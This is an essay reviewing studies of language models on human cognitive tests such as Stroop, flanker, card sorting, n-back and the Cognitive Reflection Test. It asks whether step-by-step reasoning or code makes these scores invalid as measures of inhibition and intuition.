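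In one set of experiments, a chain of thought of up to about 250 words helped ordinary models only modestly on hard problems, and mainly when the inputs were short. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not have this word limit, did very well, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

This theory does not fully explain the flanker result. Finding the letter at a given position is easy under the theory ($a = 0$ and $b = 1$), and this includes finding the middle letter of a row, so the theory does not predict that models should fail when they answer directly. But it assumes that the network knows the exact position of every token, and Schnabel and colleagues note that real transformers can fail at this. Writing a number beside each letter would help with that weakness, so trouble with positions seems a more likely reason for the flanker errors than a general limit on how much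 information attention can carry.

### Memory and card sorting

Reasoning helped much less on the other tasks that de Langis and colleagues tried. It improved some weak scores for repeating digits in reverse, but accuracy stayed well below perfect. On a task that combines judging sentences with remembering words, the reasoning versions did no better than the ordinary ones. Many errors occurred because the model kept repeating its reasoning and never settled on an answer.

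The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is closer to a test of inhibition. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match was right. The rule sometimes changes without warning, and the person then has to stop using the old one. Healthy adults get about 77 per cent of the cards right.

Across three versions of the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 28 and 33 per cent when it answered directly, and its reasoning version scored between 14 and 30 per cent. Choosing one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33 per cent, so neither version appears to have learned much from the feedback. Qwen3-8B did somewhat better with reasoning, scoring 47, 53 and 22 per cent, compared with 30, 39 and 30 per cent for Qwen2-7B. But Qwen2-7B is an older model, so reasoning may not be responsible for the difference.

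The reasoning often reached the 30,000-token limit before finishing, and it sometimes included cards that did not exist. These scores therefore partly reflect whether a small model can finish its reasoning, and larger models may do better.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) also found that step-by-step reasoning greatly improved scores on the same test. Hao, Alexandre and Yu gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64 cards in each run. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row, which counted as completing a category. They prompted each model both to answer directly and to reason step by step, so differences in training cannot explain the result.

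With the cards described in text, the models completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 categories when they answered directly and 4.6 to 5.0 with reasoning. Thirty people averaged 4.73. With images, the models averaged 0.1 or 0.2 categories when they answered directly and 2.5 to 4.8 with reasoning. The text results were similar when the researchers replaced the cards with invented planetary systems, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised a famous test.

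It is less clear that reasoning helped the models suppress an old rule. When they answered directly from text, they completed a category in only three to five runs out of ten. In the other runs the rule never changed, so there was no old rule to suppress. With reasoning, errors that did not involve an old rule fell from 23–30 per run to 2–4. Errors from sticking with an old rule fell less, from 10–16 to 6–8. Most of the improvement seems to have come from finding the rule.

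*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that the best of ten recent reasoning models matched or exceeded people on a text version of this test. The study did not run the test with reasoning turned off, so the contribution of reasoning is unknown. It did give the models automatic notes that restated the current rule guess and the feedback so far. The notes tended to help, especially on the harder image version, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. This weakly supports the idea that models benefit from having intermediate results in writing.

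More reasoning can also lower a score. Four models did better with reasoning turned off on a multiple-choice text version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a visual pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues think the seven wrong options mislead models when they reason at length. The test measures abstract reasoning more than inhibition, but the result shows that models don't always perform best with reasoning turned on.

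### Outdated information and habitual answers

The clearest null result for step-by-step reasoning comes from a test of whether models can ignore outdated information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to up to 46 items, such as blood pressure readings, and asked for the latest value of each. Each item was updated up to 400 times. Accuracy fell steadily as the updates accumulated, and the models often answered with an earlier value.

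Wang and Sun compared four pairs of models with and without reasoning. The reasoning version did better in one pair and equally well or worse in the other three. Some of these pairs, like the Llama pair in the flanker study, were separately trained models. The reasoning versions also ran out of space before finishing the longer tests, so the comparison covers only about 100 updates per item.

The lookup explanation may partly account for the difference from the flanker task. A model can easily copy out a row of seven letters and then find the answer. With 46 items and 100 updates each, there are 4,600 values, which are hard to copy in full. If the model tries to write down only the latest ones, it has to overcome the interference to do so. Wang and Sun also had models state where in the text the answer was. The models correctly said it was at the end, but were no better at retrieving it.

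In an older experiment, *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) created a habit within the prompt by showing models a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, followed by one whose correct answer was B. With 25 examples, Llama3-8b answered 6 per cent of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 36 per cent when the examples had mixed answers. Having the models explain their reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

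Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off for the Stroop or go/no-go task. The "increasing computation" in the title of Wang and colleagues' image study refers to larger models, not longer reasoning. Hou and colleagues' 54 models include three reasoning models, but these differ from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-5's perfect score on long Stroop lists doesn't show that effect either, because it came from running a program.

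These comparisons would be easy to run with a model like Qwen3-32B. The text version of the Stroop task is more promising than the go/no-go task, because many models still make errors on it when they answer directly. Hou and colleagues' largest models already made no errors of this kind on the go/no-go task, so reasoning could help only smaller models there.

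## Does reasoning change what an inhibition test measures?

Models do far better on the flanker task when they reason, but those scores are evidence about inhibition only if the task still measures it. Suketu Patel, first author on the study of long Stroop lists, thinks it does not. Dolan quotes Patel as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning and code generation are "really just avoiding" the task. Other researchers reply that a model that has to answer immediately may fail at something it can do.

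### Patel's argument

Patel's remarks amount to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Stroop task measures how well someone suppresses the habit of reading words.
2. If a strategy removes the need to suppress reading, the score no longer measures that ability.
3. Chain-of-thought reasoning and code are strategies of this kind.
4. Therefore, a score that a model gets by reasoning or running code does not measure its ability to suppress reading.

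Patel applies the same standard to people. In Patel's view, a person invalidates the test if they blur their vision, verbalise the answer or use a tool that keeps them from reading the word. For example, somebody looking at the screen through frosted glass could name every colour correctly without having to ignore any words.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who counts these scores as evidence of inhibition has to reject at least one premise.

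### Does the Stroop task measure suppression of reading?

*Application of the ex-Gaussian function to the effect of the word blindness* states that most theories attribute Stroop interference to competition between responses. On this view, people who see GREEN printed in red read the word whether they want to or not, and they have trouble saying "red" because "green" is also ready to be said. They suppress the response "green" and may not suppress the reading at all. Patel could easily accept this correction, because Patel also described the task as a test of conflict resolution.

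The meaning of a difference between two people's scores is less clear. In one experiment in *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, people looked at words and coloured objects without responding to them. The researchers recorded the P3, an electrical brain response that tends to come later when a stimulus takes longer to process. The difference between the timing of a person's P3 for colours and for words correlated with their Stroop interference. Passive viewing requires little or no control, so the researchers doubt that people's interference scores differ mainly because some people have better control. A person with a low score may instead read slowly relative to how fast they name colours.

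Scores on different inhibition tests also don't always correlate. *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation* cites earlier evidence of this for the flanker and Stroop tasks, and its own data showed no correlation between a Stroop test and another test of attention. Noisy scores could hide a real relationship, but an argument about the Stroop task may still not apply to the flanker task, which is the source of nearly all the evidence on reasoning.

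Patel's first premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what incongruent trials require than as an explanation of why some people score lower than others.

### What happens when people avoid the word

Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*, tested four such strategies: looking away from the word, blurring one's vision, focusing on a single letter, and rehearsing the instruction. They analysed data from 57 psychology students who pressed keys to report ink colours. Each student did one block of 144 trials without a strategy and one block with each strategy. The table gives average response times in milliseconds and the interference scores calculated from them.

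| Strategy | Congruent | Incongruent | Interference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 682 | 808 | 126 |
| Looking away | 771 | 815 | 44 |
| Blurring | 739 | 821 | 82 |
| Single letter | 766 | 880 | 114 |
| Rehearsing the instruction | 689 | 804 | 115 |

Looking away removed about two thirds of the interference and blurring removed about one third, but neither strategy made people faster on incongruent trials. Looking away slowed them by 89 milliseconds on congruent trials and 7 on incongruent ones, so the interference score fell mainly because people slowed down on the easier, congruent trials. Palfi and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured interference against neutral words such as SHIP. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would wrongly conclude that people had become better at inhibition.

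This is good evidence for Patel's second premise. In a follow-up experiment, Palfi and colleagues also excluded a participant who admitted to blurring their vision in the block without strategies, as Patel says researchers should.

Rehearsing the instruction is different, because the word stays visible and the person still has to ignore it. Students said they rehearsed the instruction on 86 per cent of trials in that block, and their response times hardly changed. On their own measure, Palfi and colleagues found a reduction in interference of 0 milliseconds, but they did not have enough data to rule out a modest benefit. They also cite evidence that people rehearse the instruction spontaneously in ordinary Stroop tasks. So normal human scores probably already reflect some inner speech, and psychologists do not discard them for that reason.

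Verbalising the answer is a strange example for Patel to include, because it does not avoid the conflict, unless Patel has something more specific in mind. Stroop's students said the colours aloud because that was the task. If a person sees GREEN in red ink and says "red" under their breath, they have already chosen the colour over the word.

### Are code and reasoning alike?

Code seems to avoid the conflict. A program that measures pixel colour doesn't read the letters, so it does equally well whether they spell GREEN, SHIP or nothing. Its output shows that the model understood the instruction and can write a program. Patel told Dolan that some models are inconsistent about whether they run code, so an evaluator who leaves code tools on may average results from two different tests.

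The same network reads the words and writes the chain of thought. Suppose a model sees GREEN in red ink and writes, "The word is GREEN. The ink is red. The answer is red." After writing "The ink is", it has to produce "red" even though the word "green" appears both in the image and in its own text. The conflict still occurs, but during the reasoning, and the final answer only copies the result.

When the model first names the ink in its reasoning, the conflict between the word and the ink colour might be weaker, because "The ink is" is a more immediate cue than an instruction at the top of the prompt, or stronger, because the model has just written "GREEN". An evaluator could check by comparing the probability of the correct colour at that point on congruent and incongruent trials. If it is lower on incongruent trials, the word is still interfering.

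Chains of thought also vary in what they contain:

- **Restating the rule.** The model writes that it has to name the ink and ignore the word. People do the same when they rehearse the instruction, and it leaves the conflict in place.
- **Correcting a slip.** The model writes "green", notices that this is the word, and changes its answer to "red". Stroop told his students to correct their errors too, but their corrections added to their times. A model's correction costs nothing if the evaluator scores only the final answer.
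- **Reworking the stimulus.** The model numbers the letters in a flanker row and looks up the middle one. This is the closest to looking away.

Only the last of these clearly fits Patel's description. It may be common in the flanker task, where the reasoning was about equally long on congruent and incongruent rows. If an evaluator counted tokens as time, a reasoning model would closely resemble Palfi and colleagues' students when they looked away, slow on every trial and with little difference between the conditions. However, reasoning helped the models most on the difficult trials, where looking away did not help the students.

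Patel also told Dolan that thinking, tool use and code are each "bolted onto a base model that still propagates errors". This seems to undercut Patel's own argument about reasoning, because reasoning has not avoided the conflict if the network's reading errors can still reach the answer through it.

In a possible example from the PNAS Nexus press release, the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten incongruent words in January 2025, without any instructions. Claude recognised the Stroop task and wrote out how the words and colours were related, but got three of the ten wrong. This is weak evidence because it was a single conversation, but writing about the task evidently did not remove the conflict.

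Patel's third premise is therefore true of code, plausible for some reasoning on the flanker task, and unproven for reasoning on the Stroop task.

### Can a model have an ability that it fails to show?

The main case for allowing reasoning starts from the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a person or system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

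Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence. He takes his examples from research on infants and animals. Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

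Removing such an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone's recommendations do not clearly support either side of the dispute about reasoning. He suggests adapting the task to each species, which might mean letting a model write out its reasoning. But he also suggests placing human-like limits on machines, which might mean not allowing this, since a person taking a Stroop test has about a second to answer each item.

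In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction more directly to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They also describe two mistakes that evaluators make when they hold models to human standards.

A model can fail a test even when it has the competence being tested. A student may fail to solve a mathematics problem in their head and then solve it immediately with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf think a model that has to answer directly is often in the same position, because a single forward pass allows so little computation. They call this a test-time computational bottleneck.

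Their best example is a model, built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose before it produces a word. In one test item, somebody puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. Asked what was too big, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The model wrote no reasoning, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation.

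The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because people do not use it. In their view, a network that learns a method of addition that works for any pair of numbers can add, even if people use a different method. A network that had only memorised a long list of sums could not add, because it would fail on new ones.

Patel's second premise does not make this mistake, since it rules out the same shortcuts for people. The charge applies better to Patel's claim that real control inhibits a habit, whereas a transformer only gives it less weight. If giving the word less weight reliably produced the right colour in new kinds of lists, it is hard to see why that should not count as inhibition. Patel also doubts that the models' control would generalise, and Millière and Rathkopf would agree that generalisation matters.

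Their argument is harder to apply to inhibition than to mathematics. They count interference from another process inside the network among the factors that can hide a competence. For example, a network may have learned a general method of addition but still give wrong answers because memorised answers interfere. Excusing those errors makes sense in a test of addition. But in a test of inhibition, the evaluator wants to measure interference from habits, so excusing it would leave nothing to test.

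### Evidence that the test format hides abilities

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) provide some of the main evidence that models can have abilities that tests don't reveal. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

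In the demanding version of the grammar test, the researchers asked the model to pick the more correct of two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding version, they checked which sentence the model considered more probable. They tested prediction of the last word of a passage in a similar way. For number patterns and for problems with a tempting wrong answer, the model wrote its own answer in the demanding version, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options in the less demanding one.

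For the tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy on the less demanding version and $p_{\text{high}}$ is accuracy on the more demanding one. A hypothetical model that scores 80 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second has a gap of $\ln 4 - \ln 1$, or about 1.39.

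Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant for number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046). The researchers also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding format.

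The fourth ability is the closest to inhibition, because the model has to reject a tempting answer. For this ability, the relation with model size was not significant, and the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. An easier format did not reveal an existing ability to resist it.

Hu and Frank did not test chain-of-thought prompting, and their results support its use only by analogy. They reduced the auxiliary demands by removing a step unrelated to the ability being tested. Reasoning leaves those demands in place and gives the model more computation to meet them. It can also add a demand, because the model has to write a long text without losing track. Evaluators can apply Hu and Frank's method to the Stroop task without reasoning, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "red" and "green" as the next word.

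### When a model does a different task

A model can also get a low score because it has misunderstood the instructions. Hu and Lewis studied this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) with the n-back task, a test of working memory. The participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters T, Z, T, the last letter is a match.

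An earlier study found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and concluded that the model's working memory held about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis gave the same 50 sequences of 24 letters to GPT-3.5 and seven open models, with instructions and a full demonstration. The models had to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched, so the researchers could see which letter each model had used.

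All eight models were perfect on the 1-back task. On the 2-back task, the four weakest named the correct letter only 9 to 15 per cent of the time. The worst of them, Qwen 1.5 14B, was instead doing the 1-back task almost perfectly throughout. The researchers also gave this model ten short practice sequences with corrections, and it never got two in a row right. It was remembering the wrong letter very reliably, so its failure was not a memory limit. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99 per cent on the 2-back task and 93 per cent on the 3-back task.

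Gemma 2 27B started with the 2-back task but drifted into the 1-back task about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis filled its earlier replies with 1-back answers, it became more likely to give 1-back answers afterwards. This supports the suggestion that models on long Stroop lists copy their own mistakes, although n-back is a different task.

Misunderstood instructions do not explain every failure on the n-back task. Gong and Zhang trained transformers directly on the task in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, so performance did not depend on interpreting instructions. They argue that the attention mechanism limits working memory capacity.

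Hu and Lewis also tried having the models recite the most recent letters before each answer. Accuracy improved considerably, even in the weakest models. But they reported these results only for comparison. They argued that reciting "changes the original task" into one that allows verbal rehearsal, and that people would not have time to recite every letter. They therefore share Patel's concern about written steps, even though their main finding is that low scores can be misleading.

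The reason for the improvement is unclear because the new answer format also explained the task in more detail. It may have corrected the misunderstanding, made the letters easier to remember, or both. The same uncertainty arises when reasoning improves a Stroop score. If reasoning helps by clarifying that the task is to report the ink color, the earlier score was too low for a reason unrelated to inhibition. Clearer instructions and a few neutral practice trials should then help about as much as reasoning does. If they don't, misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

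### Capacity or fast control?

Much of the disagreement is about what inhibition is supposed to be. Millière and Rathkopf's example of a student with pen and paper illustrates this. If the test is meant to show whether the student can solve equations, taking away the paper hides their ability, but if it is meant to test mental arithmetic, giving the same student paper for the same problem invalidates it.

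Inhibition can also mean the ability to give the response a task requires despite a strong habit, however long that takes. Luo and colleagues define cognitive control in roughly this way, as the ability to coordinate thought and action flexibly in pursuit of goals, without mentioning speed. Under this definition, a limit on computation is an auxiliary demand, and a model should be allowed to reason.

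Inhibition can also mean fast control, the ability to stop a habitual response before it comes out. On this definition, limited processing is part of the construct, so a model that needs 300 words of reasoning to name a colour lacks the ability even if it always gets the colour right.

The second reading is much closer to how psychologists use the Stroop and flanker tasks. If these tasks were meant to measure what people can do without hurrying, nearly every adult would get full marks.

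An evaluator can still choose the first reading, but would then need a different human comparison. When Qwen reasoned, it did better than people on the incongruent flanker rows, but those people were responding quickly. The appropriate comparison is with people who have as long as they like, and they would presumably score close to 100 per cent.

### Does a direct answer measure automaticity?

Direct answers may not measure what the tests measure in people, even if Patel is right about reasoning. Of the features Moors lists, evaluators most often have speed in mind when they ask for a direct answer. But in an ordinary transformer, every forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the model is reading a familiar word or working out a difficult sum. A direct answer limits how much computation the model can do, but within that limit, speed can't separate automatic from controlled processing.

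The single pass can also include some control. When a model correctly answers "red" to the word GREEN in red ink, the instruction must have affected how it used the word and the colour. The answer therefore reflects both the reading habit and whatever the network did to overcome it, as a person's answer does.

"Direct" answering also means different things for different models. A model like Geiping and colleagues' can process a question dozens of times before its first word, which an evaluator who looks only at the text would not notice. Forcing reasoning models to answer at once may produce errors that come from the unfamiliar format.

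Testers also risk holding models to a stricter standard than people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of human competence, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. The students in Palfi and colleagues' experiment had two seconds between each response and the next word, which is plenty of time to think "name the colour". A model that can't write anything before answering has no such opportunity. Letting it write out the rule before it sees each word, then requiring an immediate answer, would match the students' conditions more closely.

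A definition of automaticity that does not depend on time would be easier to apply to a network. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes automatic responses as defaults that come from frequency or practice, and controlled responses as ones that take fuller account of the task. It gives the example of people with frontal brain damage who set out for an unfamiliar place and end up somewhere they often go.

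On that definition, an evaluator can measure how much the word still affects the answer when the instruction is to ignore it. For GREEN in red ink, one way to do this is

$$I = \ln P(\text{"green"} \mid \text{GREEN in red}) - \ln P(\text{"green"} \mid \text{XXXXX in red})$$

with the same instruction to name the ink in both cases. If the word has no effect, $I$ is zero. If $I$ is 2, the word has made the wrong answer about seven times as likely, even if the model still answers "red".

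This score can detect interference that accuracy misses, but it is no better than a human interference score at distinguishing a weak habit from strong inhibition. Training could help distinguish them. MacLeod and Dunbar changed the balance between two habits by having people practise naming shapes, and researchers could do the same with a network by training it further on reading or naming colours. If direct answers reflect a reading habit, $I$ should rise with more training on reading and fall with more training on naming colours.

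## Is reasoning fair on the Cognitive Reflection Test?

Letting a model reason is much easier to defend on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) than on the Stroop task. The CRT, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, has three short questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. People who take it can usually think for as long as they like, so a model that has to answer directly is at a disadvantage.

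### The bat and the ball

In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people's first thought is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x + 1.00$, so

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, \qquad 2x = 0.10, \qquad x = 0.05$$

and the ball costs 5 cents. People who say 10 cents have subtracted $1.00 from $1.10, as if $1.00 were the price of the bat. In every question of this form, the correct answer is exactly half the intuitive one.

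The other two questions also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, not 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake in 47 days, not 24.

*Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?* describes a typical procedure, in which people typed their answers with no time limit. Some researchers set a limit, but it can be as generous as the minute per question allowed in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026). People seem to use the time, since *Slower is not always better* found that correct answers to the bat-and-ball question took longer than intuitive wrong ones.

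However, the test is meant to measure whether people stop and reflect without being told to. An evaluator who adds "think step by step" gives the model a hint that people don't get. The closest match to the human procedure is to ask the question without saying how to answer it. Even this doesn't work well for a reasoning model that writes a chain of thought before every answer. Its score shows that it can solve the problem, but not whether it would have detected that this problem needed more thought than most.

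### How intuitive errors rose and fell

The main study of language models on the CRT is now mostly of historical interest. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The original questions and their solutions were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers used 150 new ones, 50 of each type. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The researchers also gave the questions to 455 people.

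The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. When asked how many days a growing colony of bats would take to half-fill a cave, GPT-1 replied "a lot". As the models improved, they began to make the same mistakes as people. Intuitive errors rose from under 5 per cent of answers in the early models to between 70 and 90 per cent in the largest GPT-3 models, compared with 55 per cent in people. These errors then fell to 15 per cent in ChatGPT-3.5 and to zero in ChatGPT-4.

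GPT-3 replied with a phrase or a single sentence, whereas 97 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and about 85 per cent of ChatGPT-4's included some unprompted written reasoning.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether the reasoning mattered by telling the largest GPT-3 model to use algebra and the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it.

| Participant | Instruction | Answers with written reasoning | Correct | Intuitive errors |
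|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | Almost none | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | None | 0% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | Use algebra | 100% | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | None | 97% | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Shortest answer | 0% | Within about 4 points of 59% | Not given |
| ChatGPT-4 | None | 84% | 95% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | Shortest answer | 0% | 88% | 10% |

When GPT-3 used algebra, its intuitive errors fell by 51 points, but its correct answers rose by only 23 because it often made a different mistake instead. When ChatGPT-4 had to be brief, its score fell by 7 points and some intuitive errors returned. The small change for ChatGPT-3.5 was not statistically significant.

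Preventing these two models from reasoning therefore made little difference, even though people faced no such restriction. The comparison is also unusually clean, because the researchers checked that the written reasoning had disappeared. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that asking for the answer alone often doesn't stop models from writing out their reasoning.

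### Good intuition or familiar questions?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models have "well-developed intuitions" that let them solve the problems without writing out their reasoning. Another explanation is that the models had seen many similar questions in training. The researchers themselves warn that some models may have solved the more formulaic questions "from memory".

New wording prevents a model from recalling the answer to a particular question, but not from learning a rule for the whole type. It could solve bat-and-ball questions by subtracting the smaller number from the larger and halving the result, and lily-pad questions by subtracting one day from the total. A model with these rules would get full marks without detecting the conflict between the intuitive answer and the correct one.

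Such rules are easy to pick up. In another experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 some solved examples before each question. Its accuracy rose from 2 to 92 per cent on the machine questions after two examples, and from 12 to 92 per cent on the doubling questions after seven. The bat-and-ball questions needed more examples, with accuracy rising from 0 to 78 per cent after 30, but a model's training data could easily contain that many.

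The researchers' view of this explanation seems to have changed. In a June 2023 version, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 specifically on such questions. By October, in the published paper, they thought it likely that the models had encountered enough similar questions to answer them intuitively. The two claims are compatible, because training data from the internet can include thousands of puzzles that nobody chose specifically.

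The small gap between ChatGPT-4's direct and reasoned answers is inconclusive. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) points out that memorised answers should help a model most when it answers directly, which would narrow the gap. But the gap would also be small for a model that could do the algebra without writing out the steps.

A better test changes the question so that the intuitive answer is correct. If the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that has learned to halve the difference between the total and the bat's price will answer 5 cents.

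*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine recent models, with their thinking modes off, got 84.9 per cent of the originals right but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5 per cent right, compared with 50.5 per cent of the originals. The more closely a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

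On the CRT itself, the evidence from altered questions is more favourable to models. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options and writes no reasoning. It chose the correct answer on 99 per cent of Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 questions. Those questions had been public for years, but Jev also got 96 per cent of the altered versions right, so it was not simply avoiding the tempting answer.

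Jev had four options to choose from, which makes the task easier. It only had to check that a 5-cent ball means a $1.05 bat and a total of $1.10, whereas most people taking the CRT have to produce the answer themselves. But even with options listed, a model can still choose the intuitive wrong answer. GPT-3 did so 72.7 per cent of the time on Hagendorff and Fabi's multiple-choice versions, and chose the correct answer only 11.7 per cent of the time.

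Hagendorff and colleagues also used questions with a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (the church is in Barcelona). ChatGPT-3.5 identified the error in 74 per cent of these questions and ChatGPT-4 in 88 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3. The ChatGPT models did this without written reasoning, according to the study's preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). No single formula works for such varied questions, so these results are better evidence of a general ability than the CRT scores.

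Training and intuition may be compatible explanations. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that a sequence of reasoning steps can become automatic with enough practice, in people as well as in models. On this view, an intuition should be judged by how widely the learned procedure works, so a rule that halves the difference whether or not the question says "more than" is a poor intuition, even if it earns full marks on the standard test.

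### What people answer first

Psychologists can measure people's intuitive answers separately with the two-response procedure, in which people answer each question twice, first in a hurry and then at their own pace.

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball question. One concerned a building with 340 dogs and cats and 300 more dogs than cats. Each trial went as follows:

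1. The person saw a pattern of four crosses in a grid and had to remember it.
2. The question appeared with four possible answers, and the person had five seconds to choose one. Earlier tests had shown that this was about the time needed to read it.
3. The person picked out the pattern from four alternatives.
4. The same question appeared again, with no time limit and nothing to remember.

The deadline and the memory task were meant to prevent deliberation before the first answer. The researchers excluded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the pattern.

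Most people, 38 of the 62, were usually wrong both times throughout. Another 14 gave a correct final answer to the first question and mostly stayed correct. The remaining 10 started out wrong but worked out the solution before the twentieth question. After solving one or two questions by thinking, people in these last two groups usually got the next ones right within the five seconds.

In the larger set of studies, *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many people whose final answer was correct had already been correct the first time. They argue that these people deliberate to check a good intuition rather than to replace a bad one. This challenges the usual dual-process account, in which slow thinking corrects fast thinking. In their earlier work on logic problems, according to rough figures in *The Psychologist*, people were right immediately about 30 per cent of the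 time and corrected a wrong first answer about 10 per cent of the time. Roughly three quarters of the correct final answers had therefore been correct from the start.

The same can be estimated for ChatGPT-4. It got 88 per cent of the questions right when it answered directly and 95 per cent right when it was free to reason. It must therefore have answered between 83 per cent (88 + 95 − 100) and 88 per cent of the questions correctly both ways. Dividing these figures by 95 shows that it could directly answer between 87 and 93 per cent of the questions it got right when free to reason. ChatGPT-4 resembled successful human reasoners in this respect, though it was given different questions.

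Raoelison and De Neys's results suggest that people's correct intuitions on this problem are often very recent. Of the 14 people whose final answers were correct from the start, only 5 also had correct first hunches from the start. Most of the others had to work out the answer at least once. Familiarity may have helped too, since 17 participants said they had seen the original problem and gave its correct answer. If practice is a reason to doubt a model's quick answers, it is also a reason to doubt many of these people's quick answers.

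### Two human baselines

With the two-response procedure, evaluators can compare a model's direct answers with people's first answers, and its reasoned answers with people's final ones.

GPT-3's 5 per cent accuracy seems far below the 38 per cent for people, but GPT-3 answered directly, and Hagendorff and colleagues mention no deadline for their human participants. In Raoelison and De Neys's study, only about 5 of 62 people (8 per cent) clearly had the right first hunch from the first question, while 14 (23 per cent) got that question right after thinking. The two studies used different formats, and the 8 per cent is only a rough estimate, but GPT-3 may have done about as badly as people who have to answer in five seconds.

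The mismatch makes ChatGPT-4's result more impressive, because its direct answers were far better than those of people who apparently had as much time as they wanted.

An evaluator who wants to use both baselines should give people and models the same questions in the same format. Asking the model each question in two separate conversations, one with reasoning and one without, prevents its first answer from influencing its second. But people remember their first answers, so letting the model revise its answer in the same conversation would be closer to the human procedure. Both methods are worth trying.

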